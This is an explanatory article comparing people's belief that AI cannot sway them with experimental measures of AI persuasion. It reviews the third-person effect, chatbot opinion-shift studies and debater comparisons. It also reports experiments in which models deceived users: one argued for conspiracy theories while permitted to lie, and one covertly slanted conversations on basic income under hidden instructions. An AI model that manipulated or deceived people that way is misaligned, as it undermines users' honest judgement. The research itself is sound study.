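# Felt immunity to AI persuasion and measured susceptibility

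## What is being compared, and how each side is measured

Felt immunity to AI persuasion is a person's belief that a message from an AI system would not change their view, or would change it less than it would change other people's. Measured susceptibility is the average change in opinion that such a message causes. Researchers assess felt immunity by asking people about themselves and susceptibility by running experiments, and the results may not agree.

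Suppose someone says that no chatbot could change their mind about rent control. They rate their support for a cap on rents at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, argue with a chatbot for ten minutes, and then rate it at 58. The drop alone doesn't show that the chatbot moved them or that they were wrong about themselves. They might have said 58 the second time without any conversation, since people rarely give the same number twice on a question they haven't thought much about. Their claim that a chatbot couldn't change their mind can also mean more than one thing.

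### Two forms of felt immunity

Felt immunity can be an absolute claim ("AI would not shift my views") or a comparative one ("AI would shift my views less than it would shift other people's"). A person can hold either claim without the other. For example, someone who expects to shift by five points and everyone else to shift by twenty holds only the comparative claim, while someone who thinks chatbots persuade nobody holds only the absolute one.

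Both forms appear in surveys about older media. For the absolute form, *This unfavorable poll result for my candidate doesn’t affect me but others* cites earlier work reporting that few voters admit that opinion polls influence them. For the comparative form, *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects* drew on surveys in two midwestern American cities, where almost 90% of respondents judged that mass media influenced them less than it influenced other people.

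The absolute claim of immunity is false if the message moves the person at all. To test it, a researcher needs people who make the claim and a way to measure whether the message moves them. How susceptible they think other people are is irrelevant. Because nobody can both have a conversation and not have it, an experiment gives the average effect on a group, not the effect on any one person. It can show at most that people who called themselves immune moved by a certain number of points on average, and some of them may still have been right.

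Testing the comparative claim requires measuring two effects, one for the people who make it and one for everybody else. If people who call themselves immune moved by 6 points and the rest by 12, the first group would be right that they are less influenced than others but wrong that they are immune. Survey answers alone can only partly test the comparative claim. In a cross-section of the public, 90% of people cannot all be less influenced than the median person, but nearly all of them could be less influenced than the mean if a small minority moved a great deal and pulled the mean up. The phrase "other people" does not specify which comparison a respondent has in mind.

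### Measured susceptibility

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the imagined case above as an experiment with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with three statements about an issue on a 0 to 100 scale. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk to a language model instructed to persuade them or to join a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Some participants read a fixed message instead. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone rated the same three statements again.

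The effect is the difference between the groups' average answers at the end. If the people who talked to the model finish at 62 and the control group finishes at 54, the conversation caused a shift of 8 points. We can attribute the shift to the conversation because random assignment, with enough people, roughly balances the groups on everything else, including age, stubbornness, exposure to that morning's news and the tendency to answer differently the second time. The answers people gave beforehand are useful mainly for reducing noise in the comparison, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues adjust for them.

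A before-and-after difference without a control group is much weaker evidence and can be misleading in AI studies. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had a model argue against each participant's initial position, except for people who started near the middle of the scale. Someone who first answers 95 has almost no room to go up and will often drift down when asked again, which looks exactly like successful persuasion. Orchinik and Rand say that their overall change scores are not clean causal estimates, and they base their conclusions on comparing people who saw a warning with people who did not.

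The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave their control group a placebo chat about impressions of autumn, so their comparison excludes any effect of merely chatting with a machine. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave theirs information cards chosen to favour one side. Their comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which could be much less than the conversation's total effect.

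Results come in several units, and the same result can look large in one and modest in another. Velez and colleagues report one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, in three ways:

| Unit | Size of the same effect |
|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point agreement scale | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a for-or-against item | 21 |

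The top row uses Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of 5 points is a *d* of 0.2. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare results from a five-point scale with results from a hundred-point one. But *d* also depends on how much people disagreed to begin with, so the same 5-point shift would be a *d* of 0.5 if the standard deviation were 10.

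The 21 percentage points look much larger than half a scale point because Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a hypothetical ballot. They counted support as a vote for the policy and both neutrality and opposition as votes against, so a small move between "neutral" and "support" changes a whole vote. Hackenburg and colleagues instead use percentage points to mean points on the 0 to 100 agreement scale. A 10-point effect on that scale could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

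Some studies do not measure opinion at all. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers commonly use "perceived message effectiveness", a rating of how persuasive a message seems, as a stand-in for persuasion. That may be acceptable for most purposes, but it would not work here, because the rating is itself a judgement about influence, and this comparison tests how accurate such judgements are.

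### The third-person effect

Research on how people judge the influence of messages long predates chatbots. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), which proposed that people exposed to a persuasive message in the mass media generally expect it to affect others more than themselves, and that they sometimes act on that expectation.

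*Behavioral Consequences of the Third-Person Effect on Turkish Voters* (İz, 2008) retells two experiences that set Davison thinking. During the Second World War, Japanese forces on Iwo Jima aimed leaflets at a unit of Black American soldiers under white officers, telling the soldiers that this was not their war and urging them to desert. The army withdrew the unit the next day. Davison attributed the withdrawal to the officers' fear that the leaflets would influence the soldiers, though there was no sign that they had. Later, West German journalists told Davison that newspaper editorials had little effect on people like themselves but a considerable effect on ordinary readers.

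The evidence in the 1983 paper was thin. Davison ran four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each, asking them to estimate how much some communication influenced them and how much it influenced others. Three concerned elections: a theme in a campaign for governor, the results of early presidential primaries, and presidential campaign messages. The fourth was about television advertising and children. In all four, participants on average rated others as more influenced than themselves. None of the surveys measured whether the communication had actually influenced anyone.

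Later work has made up for the small numbers. McLeod, Wise and Perryman (2017), in *Thinking about the media*, found about 200 articles on the subject since 1992, and cite a pooled analysis of 106 studies in which the pattern held across different methods. The finding that people *rate* others as more influenced is about as secure as any in this field. But Davison also hypothesized that people "overestimate" the influence on others, and testing that requires comparing their ratings with a measured effect.

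One of Davison's own examples has this problem. The blog post *The Third Person Effect* quotes his discussion of two American surveys from 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitude toward Jews in the United States. In one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change. Davison took the respondents' answers about themselves as showing that attitudes had not shifted. But those answers are claims of absolute felt immunity, and we can't tell whether they were true without a comparison group. Davison seems to have seen the problem, since he goes on to ask whether people might instead underestimate the effects on themselves.

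The hypothesis has a perceptual part and a behavioural part, and researchers name them inconsistently. *Third-person perception* is the finding that people rate the influence on others higher than the influence on themselves. Strictly, the *third-person effect* includes both that perception and what people do because of it, such as supporting restrictions on a message. Many researchers use "third-person effect" for the perception alone, though İz notes that Davison accepted in 1996 that "third-person perception" was the better label for it. The distinction matters because the perception can occur without the behaviour. İz gave 285 Turkish university students a news item claiming that only two large parties could win seats in parliament, then asked how much it influenced them and others, and whether they would still vote for their own party. The students rated others as more influenced, but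 İz did not find the predicted link between this perception and a change in voting intentions.

Researchers usually combine the two ratings, presumed influence on self and presumed influence on others, into one score by subtracting the rating for self from the rating for others. McLeod and colleagues point out that this score hides how much influence people think the message has. On a seven-point scale, a person who answers 1 for self and 3 for others scores 2, and so does a person who answers 5 and 7, although the first thinks the message barely affects anyone and the second thinks it is powerful and expects to be strongly affected. Only the first is close to the absolute form of felt immunity, but a study that keeps only the difference treats the two as identical. It discards a lot of information that could help predict who wants a message restricted.

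### Persuasion and manipulation

People readily admit to being influenced in some ways but not in others. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes much the same distinction but uses "persuasion" only for influence through reasons that a person can inspect and reject. The broader definition suits the experiments better because they seldom separate rational persuasion from manipulation.

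They seldom do so because real conversations mix reasoning with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Language models mix the two as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues had the models' factual claims checked, 19% were rated more inaccurate than accurate. A participant who changed their mind after carefully weighing such a claim was reasoning, but from inaccurate information. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on how much intent one attributes to a model that gets its facts wrong.

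The distinction matters for felt immunity. A person might consistently say that they would change their mind if a chatbot gave them a good reason, and that no chatbot could trick them. They are open to rational persuasion and deny only that they can be manipulated. If they then move 12 points after a conversation full of accurate evidence, the change does not contradict either claim.

Some evidence suggests that people do sort influence in this way. Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, reanalysed earlier studies of advertising. People rated others as more influenced than themselves by advertisements that it would be undesirable to fall for, mostly commercial and political ones (*d* = 0.83). They rated themselves as more influenced by desirable ones, mainly for social causes (*d* = −0.47), although that figure rests on only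 seven results. In a larger set of 33 results on public service announcements, the reversal was much weaker (−0.16). These studies varied what the advertisement was for, not whether it used reasons or tricks, so they support the point about manipulation only indirectly.

Showing that someone is wrong to think they cannot be manipulated is harder than showing that they can be influenced. Akbulut and colleagues came closest to the right design. They gave a model the same kind of hidden goal in two conditions, and in one of them also told it to use specific manipulative techniques. But they call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because the change they measured could come from a mix of honest and manipulative elements. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how successful it was.

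## How far AI messages and conversations move opinions

In most recent experiments, one conversation with a persuasive language model moves opinion on a policy by roughly 10 to 14 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Opinions of presidential candidates move much less. Most of the effect fades within a year. Such conversations also seem to be rare in ordinary use.

### Conversations and written messages

The largest body of evidence comes from British experiments on 19 language models, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025. They count 76,977 participants, but some people may have taken part more than once, since Simon gives a figure of more than 42,000. Four of the newest commercial models moved opinion by between 8.6 and 11.8 points. The lowest and highest of these figures came from two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably equal in size. The 3-point difference presumably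 comes from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model adds only 1.6 points.

In the same study, telling a model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. People who expect AI to persuade them by profiling them and exploiting their weak spots may therefore be guarding against the wrong thing. The most effective approach looked like an ordinary argument with a lot of evidence, some of which was wrong.

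Participants who talked to a model were persuaded more than those who only read a 200-word message it had written, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5. Those figures imply that the message alone moved readers by about 7 points, around two-thirds of the conversation's effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

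Views of candidates are harder to shift. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversation raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and most among people who had opposed that candidate. Lin and colleagues found an effect of more than 10 points in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. They also ran the experiment around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in all three countries moved toward the candidate they liked less.

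A shift of 2 or 3 points is small compared with the policy results, but Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. The participants also had reason to be on their guard, since they knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

### Comparison with human persuaders

Until recently, the evidence suggested that language models persuaded about as well as people did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). But the individual results varied a lot, 7 of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. The models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and developers have since replaced them.

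Results for newer models look different. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le randomly assigned Americans to watch an unrelated video, watch a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or talk to one of four chatbots. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points on average, and the advertisement by 13.5. In a second test, chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage and shifted opinion by about 14 points, compared with about 6 for an advertisement. The researchers took the advertisement figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

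Like the ballot figures for basic income, these percentages are shares of supporters, so they are higher than averages on an agreement scale would be. The comparison is also between a clip of under a minute and an exchange in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. It is useful to a campaign that wants to know which tool moves more people who are already paying attention, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI argues better than humans do. The instruction to use facts made no difference overall and made GPT-4.1 distinctly less persuasive, which complicates the idea that AI persuades through evidence alone.

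Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared human and AI persuaders on the same task. Participants rated a policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

The study deliberately recruited skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each, and earned bonuses based on their performance relative to the AI. The study also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically each held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

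| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They went on to use more facts, but their improvement of 1 point was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average.

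The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, doing exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. For both humans and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. So the AI's advantage seems to come from how much material it can present in a quarter of an hour.

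Among participants who began by opposing the position their partner argued for, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. The AI also increased donations of real money, though the stakes were low. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

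### Persuasion toward false beliefs

None of this contradicts someone who claims only that no chatbot could trick them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that claim in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model with permission to lie then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results. The researchers also fact-checked the theories and found 91% of them false.

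The lack of a control group matters less than usual in these experiments because participants began near the middle of the scale and the model's side was assigned at random. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups is therefore a sound estimate of how much the model's side affected belief. The design alone cannot show how much of that gap came from a rise in one group and how much from a fall in the other. If belief would have risen by 2 points anyway, the true effects would be closer to 12 points up and 14 down. As evidence that such drift is small, Costello and colleagues rely on earlier experiments in which people who chatted about an unrelated subject barely changed their beliefs.

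Although the average shifts were equal, large shifts were more common when the model argued against a theory. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favor of one. Arguments in favor mostly persuaded many people that the theory might be partly true. Participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's, and the two models as about equally unbiased.

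In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than without the instruction, but still lowered belief by 11 points. The change came from the instruction to the model, as participants were no more discerning than before. This counts against the idea that people can rely on their own judgement to filter out bad arguments, at least on subjects where they start out unsure.

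### How long the effects last

Opinion shifts measured minutes after a conversation overstate its lasting influence. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month in the American election experiment.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with the debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, most of them ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months after the fundraising conversation, neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' detectably affected how much they gave.

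Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come from participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That is reasonable for the 2 points that remained but less convincing for the 11 that disappeared, which could include some politeness as well as real changes of mind that later wore off. Either way, a participant who said after ten months that the conversation had hardly changed their opinion would, on average, have been nearly right.

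### Influence in ordinary use

Researchers measured the average effect of 10 points in people they had paid to sit and talk. Outside experiments, a persuader must first get people's attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, follow the political scientist John Zaller in separating *receiving* a message from *accepting* it. Experiments ensure that people receive the message, then measure whether they accept it. Simon thinks winning someone's attention, which experiments leave out, is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

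Velez and colleagues measured both steps in a field experiment. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the service. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income. Whenever a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the chatbot was supposed to add a sentence or two for or against the policy. All participants were paid for holding at least ten conversations a week.

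The researchers expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the message, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which brought the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. It would have had even fewer chances to bring up a message on other subjects, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

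After eight weeks, the covert group had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the direction the chatbot argued, about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. On the hypothetical ballot, the difference was 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero), compared with 21 for the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the influence grew over time.

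Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on people who received the covert argument because of their assignment, and it was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. A more likely explanation is that the covert argument was short and embedded in a discussion of something else. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

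Secrecy itself does not seem to have been the obstacle, since a covert slant can evidently work when people spend a whole conversation on the subject. In a smaller test during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to half of them. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

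In most persuasion experiments nobody argues back, whereas voters in daily life hear from both sides and can ignore either, as Vargiu and Nai point out. Costello and colleagues' first experiment shows how much a reply can matter. After the misleading conversation, participants had a second one that corrected the false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's confidence that governments use aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction. People in daily life will often meet some opposing argument, though not reliably one as thorough as this correction.

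Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the wider record of political communication, arguing that most people will keep consuming little political news and that changing public opinion durably and at scale will remain difficult.

The covert result may not be the largest effect a chatbot could have. The researchers gave the chatbot a restrained instruction, used no models trained specifically to persuade, and had told participants that they might encounter persuasive content. They tested one policy for eight weeks and did not test other channels, such as writing assistants that suggest slanted wording. Other features of the design made persuasion easier. Few people have firm views on basic income, and the payments and suggested topics created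 more openings than ordinary use would. A company could seek a larger effect by making its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but users might notice and leave. Even the mild version made participants slightly less willing to keep using the service.

A political campaign can operate openly and pay for attention, as it already does with advertising. According to Simon, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. If that estimate is roughly right, AI persuasion can compete with traditional methods even though scarce attention makes it expensive.

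People also start political conversations with AI themselves. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, for the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Nearly 6% touched on politics and social issues more broadly. These are small shares of a very large number of conversations. People who discuss politics with Claude are probably more interested in politics than most, and such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

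### Right in daily life, wrong in an experiment

Someone who says "AI wouldn't change my mind" may be predicting what will happen in their own life or claiming that they can resist an argument. The basic income experiment lets us compare the two on the same issue, with people from the same sample.

The statement holds up well as a forecast. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the chatbot's argument, so it could not have moved them. Those who received it because of their assignment moved by an average of about 0.09 points on a five-point scale. Someone who had predicted that eight weeks with this chatbot would not change their view of basic income would have been right, or wrong by a negligible amount. A shift of that size across a whole electorate could still matter in a close vote.

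It is much weaker as a claim about resistance. One open conversation moved people about five times as far as the first group, which had mostly not faced a serious attempt at persuasion. The first group's smaller shift therefore doesn't show that its members would resist one.

The belief that one is less influenced than other people can come true in the same way. A person who uses chatbots only for recipes will probably be less influenced by them than someone who discusses the news with one every evening, even if both would respond identically to the same argument. This difference would disappear if the first person started discussing the news with a chatbot as often.

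Some people may resist persuasion entirely even when the average opinion shifts. If half the participants in an experiment with a 10-point average effect did not move at all, the other half must have moved by 20 points on average. That is conceivable, since 7% to 16% of participants in the first conspiracy experiment moved by 40 points or more. But the larger the share of people who feel immune, the further everyone else would have to move for all those who feel immune to be right.

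## Why people think AI sways others more than themselves

Most surveys on this question are about AI-generated misinformation or deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. They rarely cover conversations with a chatbot, although such conversations moved opinions by 10 points or more in the experiments. People usually say AI content affects others more than themselves, but many admit it could affect them too.

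### Surveys about AI-made content

In April 2024, Elon University's *AI and elections, politics and democracy* (2024) asked 1,020 American adults how confident they were that they could detect digitally altered or faked material, and then asked about most voters' ability to do so.

| Type of fake | Confident in own ability | Confident in most voters' ability |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 42% | 16% |
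| Video | 38% | 15% |
| Audio | 34% | 13% |

These people felt better at spotting fakes than other voters, but they didn't feel immune. For all three types of fake, more people lacked confidence in their own ability than had it (52% to 34% for audio). The comparison was also with "most voters". If 42% of adults really could spot a faked photo, people would be right to doubt that most voters could.

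In all three of Ahmed's (2023) studies, run in the United States and Singapore, people thought that deepfakes influenced others more than themselves and that they were better than others at recognising deepfakes. In the third study, the size of the gap people saw between themselves and others did not predict their scores on a detection test, so the gap doesn't seem to come from accurate knowledge of their own skill. In the second and third studies, both beliefs were stronger among people with high cognitive ability, who may be generalising from other tests, on which they do score better than most.

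Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, report what looks like the opposite result. Their respondents recognised that AI-generated misinformation easily influences them too. The study used 726 questionnaire responses to relate the perceived effects of this misinformation on oneself and on others to how much of it people had encountered, how realistic and how socially undesirable it seemed, and how much people knew about AI. Those who perceived stronger effects, on themselves or on others, were more inclined to take corrective action against it. Perceived effects had no significant relationship with restrictive action.

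*Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance* reports on interviews in 2024 with 45 news users in Mexico, the United States and Britain. The interviewees acknowledged that they were susceptible to AI-generated content but thought that others were more vulnerable. At least for misinformation, this counts against the claim that people feel immune, but not against the claim that they feel less susceptible than others.

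Much of the apparent conflict may therefore arise because Ahmed's main result is the difference between two ratings, while Fu and Li's is how high one of those ratings is. Differences between the samples may also contribute. Chen and Chiu (2026), in *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, found a wider gap among people who knew more about AI, so a survey with fewer such people would probably find a narrower one.

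People could also have become more modest because of changes in the technology, if fakes had become harder to spot by the time Fu and Li asked. Chen and Chiu showed people health messages written by AI or by humans, and the gap was narrower when the messages took more mental effort to judge. A person who struggles to tell what is true may assume that everyone else does too. A less likely explanation is that people respond differently just because AI produced the content. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, found minimal differences between the two kinds of fake news across 27 European countries, although they studied belief and sharing rather than presumed influence. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people identical questions about deepfakes and AI-written text.

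Neither of two American polls from 2026 asked whether a chatbot could change the respondent's own views, though both came close. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of 1,000 adults said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. Some of them may think they don't need the help, while others may worry that the chatbot would sway them, so the figure doesn't show whether they feel immune. About 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. These people have reason to think that chatbots influence others more, because others use them.

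The second poll, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 51% of adults expected AI to harm the accuracy of online news and information over the next ten years, while 12% expected it to help. In an earlier wave, the centre asked people whether they worried about losing their own job or having their hours reduced because of AI, but it asked no similar question about their own opinions. So neither poll measures how many people feel immune to a persuasive chatbot.

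### The size of the gap and when it reverses

Research on older media gives a better idea of how large the gap usually is. According to Moser and colleagues, a 2008 meta-analysis by Ye Sun and colleagues drew on 372 results. For messages that people would not want to fall for, they rated the influence on others 0.86 standard deviations higher than the influence on themselves. The gap was 0.65 for ambiguous messages. For desirable messages it was −0.17, meaning people rated themselves as slightly more influenced, but this was too small to distinguish from zero.

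If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gap of 0.86 standard deviations would be about 1.3 points. This gap shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.36 standard deviations by which one open conversation moved opinion on basic income, because the first figure is relative to how widely ratings of influence vary and the second to how widely opinions on a policy vary. The perceived gap also doesn't show how much people underestimate their own susceptibility, or whether they underestimate it.

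Moser and colleagues suspected that the result for desirable messages was small because it combined different kinds of media. A listener who dislikes rap, for example, may say that a rap song against violence had little effect on them, even though its message is desirable. Moser and colleagues therefore looked only at advertisements, which all have the same main purpose of persuading people. Among these, they found the reversal for good causes, which researchers call the first-person effect.

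The strength of this reversal depends partly on which studies are included. A separate meta-analysis of public service announcements had put it at −0.09, which did not establish a general first-person effect. Moser and colleagues got −0.16 from the same database after removing studies they considered unsuitable, though they kept some they found hard to interpret. One of these asked about anti-smoking advertisements, but most of its participants did not smoke. A non-smoker who says such an advertisement had no effect on their smoking is not claiming any special resistance to it.

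Surveys about chatbots could have the same problem. Someone who already agrees with everything a chatbot argues can't move much closer to its position. They might rate its influence on themselves as low and its influence on others as high simply because they expect other people to disagree with it at first.

### Protecting self-esteem

People may say they are hard to influence because it is flattering to think so. People tend to admire independent judgement and look down on gullibility, so admitting that a message changed one's mind can be embarrassing. If this is the cause, the gap should be largest for messages that it seems foolish to believe, and reverse for messages that a good person would respond to. The advertising results fit both predictions.

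The explanation also suggests that surveys about AI misinformation will find an unusually large gap. People asked whether "misinformation" influences them know in advance that the message is false or misleading, and hardly anyone is proud of having believed something false. Asking whether a chatbot could change their mind with good evidence would be much less threatening. People who want to seem open-minded might even say they would change their mind more readily than others would. The gap found for deepfakes therefore may not apply to conversations with AI, especially since the most persuasive models in the experiments relied on facts and evidence.

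People also differ in which influences they find embarrassing. Moser and colleagues note that an advertisement for a party's leader may seem desirable to the party's supporters and undesirable to their opponents. If self-esteem drives the gap, a Democrat should find it easier to admit that a chatbot strengthened their support for a Democratic candidate than that it persuaded them to support a Republican.

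Emotions seem to matter too. Chen and Chiu found that fear, anxiety and confusion about health misinformation were associated with a wider gap between perceived influence on others and on oneself, and hope with a narrower one. They suggest that hopeful people assume everyone wants the good news to be true, and so see less difference between themselves and others. The pattern could fit the self-esteem account, since believing a hopeful message may be less embarrassing than panicking over a frightening one. But it could equally come from feeling closer to other people, with no need to protect one's self-image.

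### Influence that leaves no trace

Self-esteem does not easily explain why people readily admit to some unflattering faults but not others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students' mean rating was 5.31 for their own susceptibility and 6.75 for the average American's.

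Students at a prestigious university might be right to think they reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 students in the following year's class to compare themselves with their classmates instead. The gap between how biased they rated themselves and others was 0.8 points, down from about 1.4 in the first group. The first group had also rated one of their parents, and they generally saw the parent as about as biased as they were and less biased than the average American. People may judge those they know well as favourably as they judge themselves, so a survey only about "other people" could produce a larger gap than one about friends.

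The second group also rated three failings that are hard to miss in oneself: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and expecting to finish work sooner than one will. The students did not rate themselves better than their classmates on these. They rated themselves slightly worse, though the difference could have been due to chance. Procrastination is unflattering, so a simple wish to look good should have led them to rate themselves better here too. Whether people think they are better than others seems to depend on whether they can notice the failing in themselves, either as it happens or from its results.

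Pronin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, but the two causes, self-esteem and awareness, were hard to separate. When psychology students judged how badly each bias reflects on people and how likely people are to become aware of it, the more unflattering biases also tended to be harder to notice (a correlation of 0.49). The researchers concluded that both causes contribute.

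Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, explain how a lack of awareness could produce the gap. People generally assume that they see the world as it is, so when someone else sees it differently, they look for something that distorted the other person's view. They may also look for bias in themselves, but they rarely find any sign of it. They usually find reasons that seem sound. They treat this as strong evidence that they are unbiased, yet give much less weight to other people's reports of finding no bias in themselves.

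The person who argued with a chatbot about rent control and moved from 70 to 58 may remember that the chatbot raised a good point about landlords taking homes off the market, so the change feels like learning. When a neighbour moves by the same amount, the person doesn't experience the neighbour's reasoning. They see only that the neighbour talked to a chatbot and came away with a different opinion, which looks like influence.

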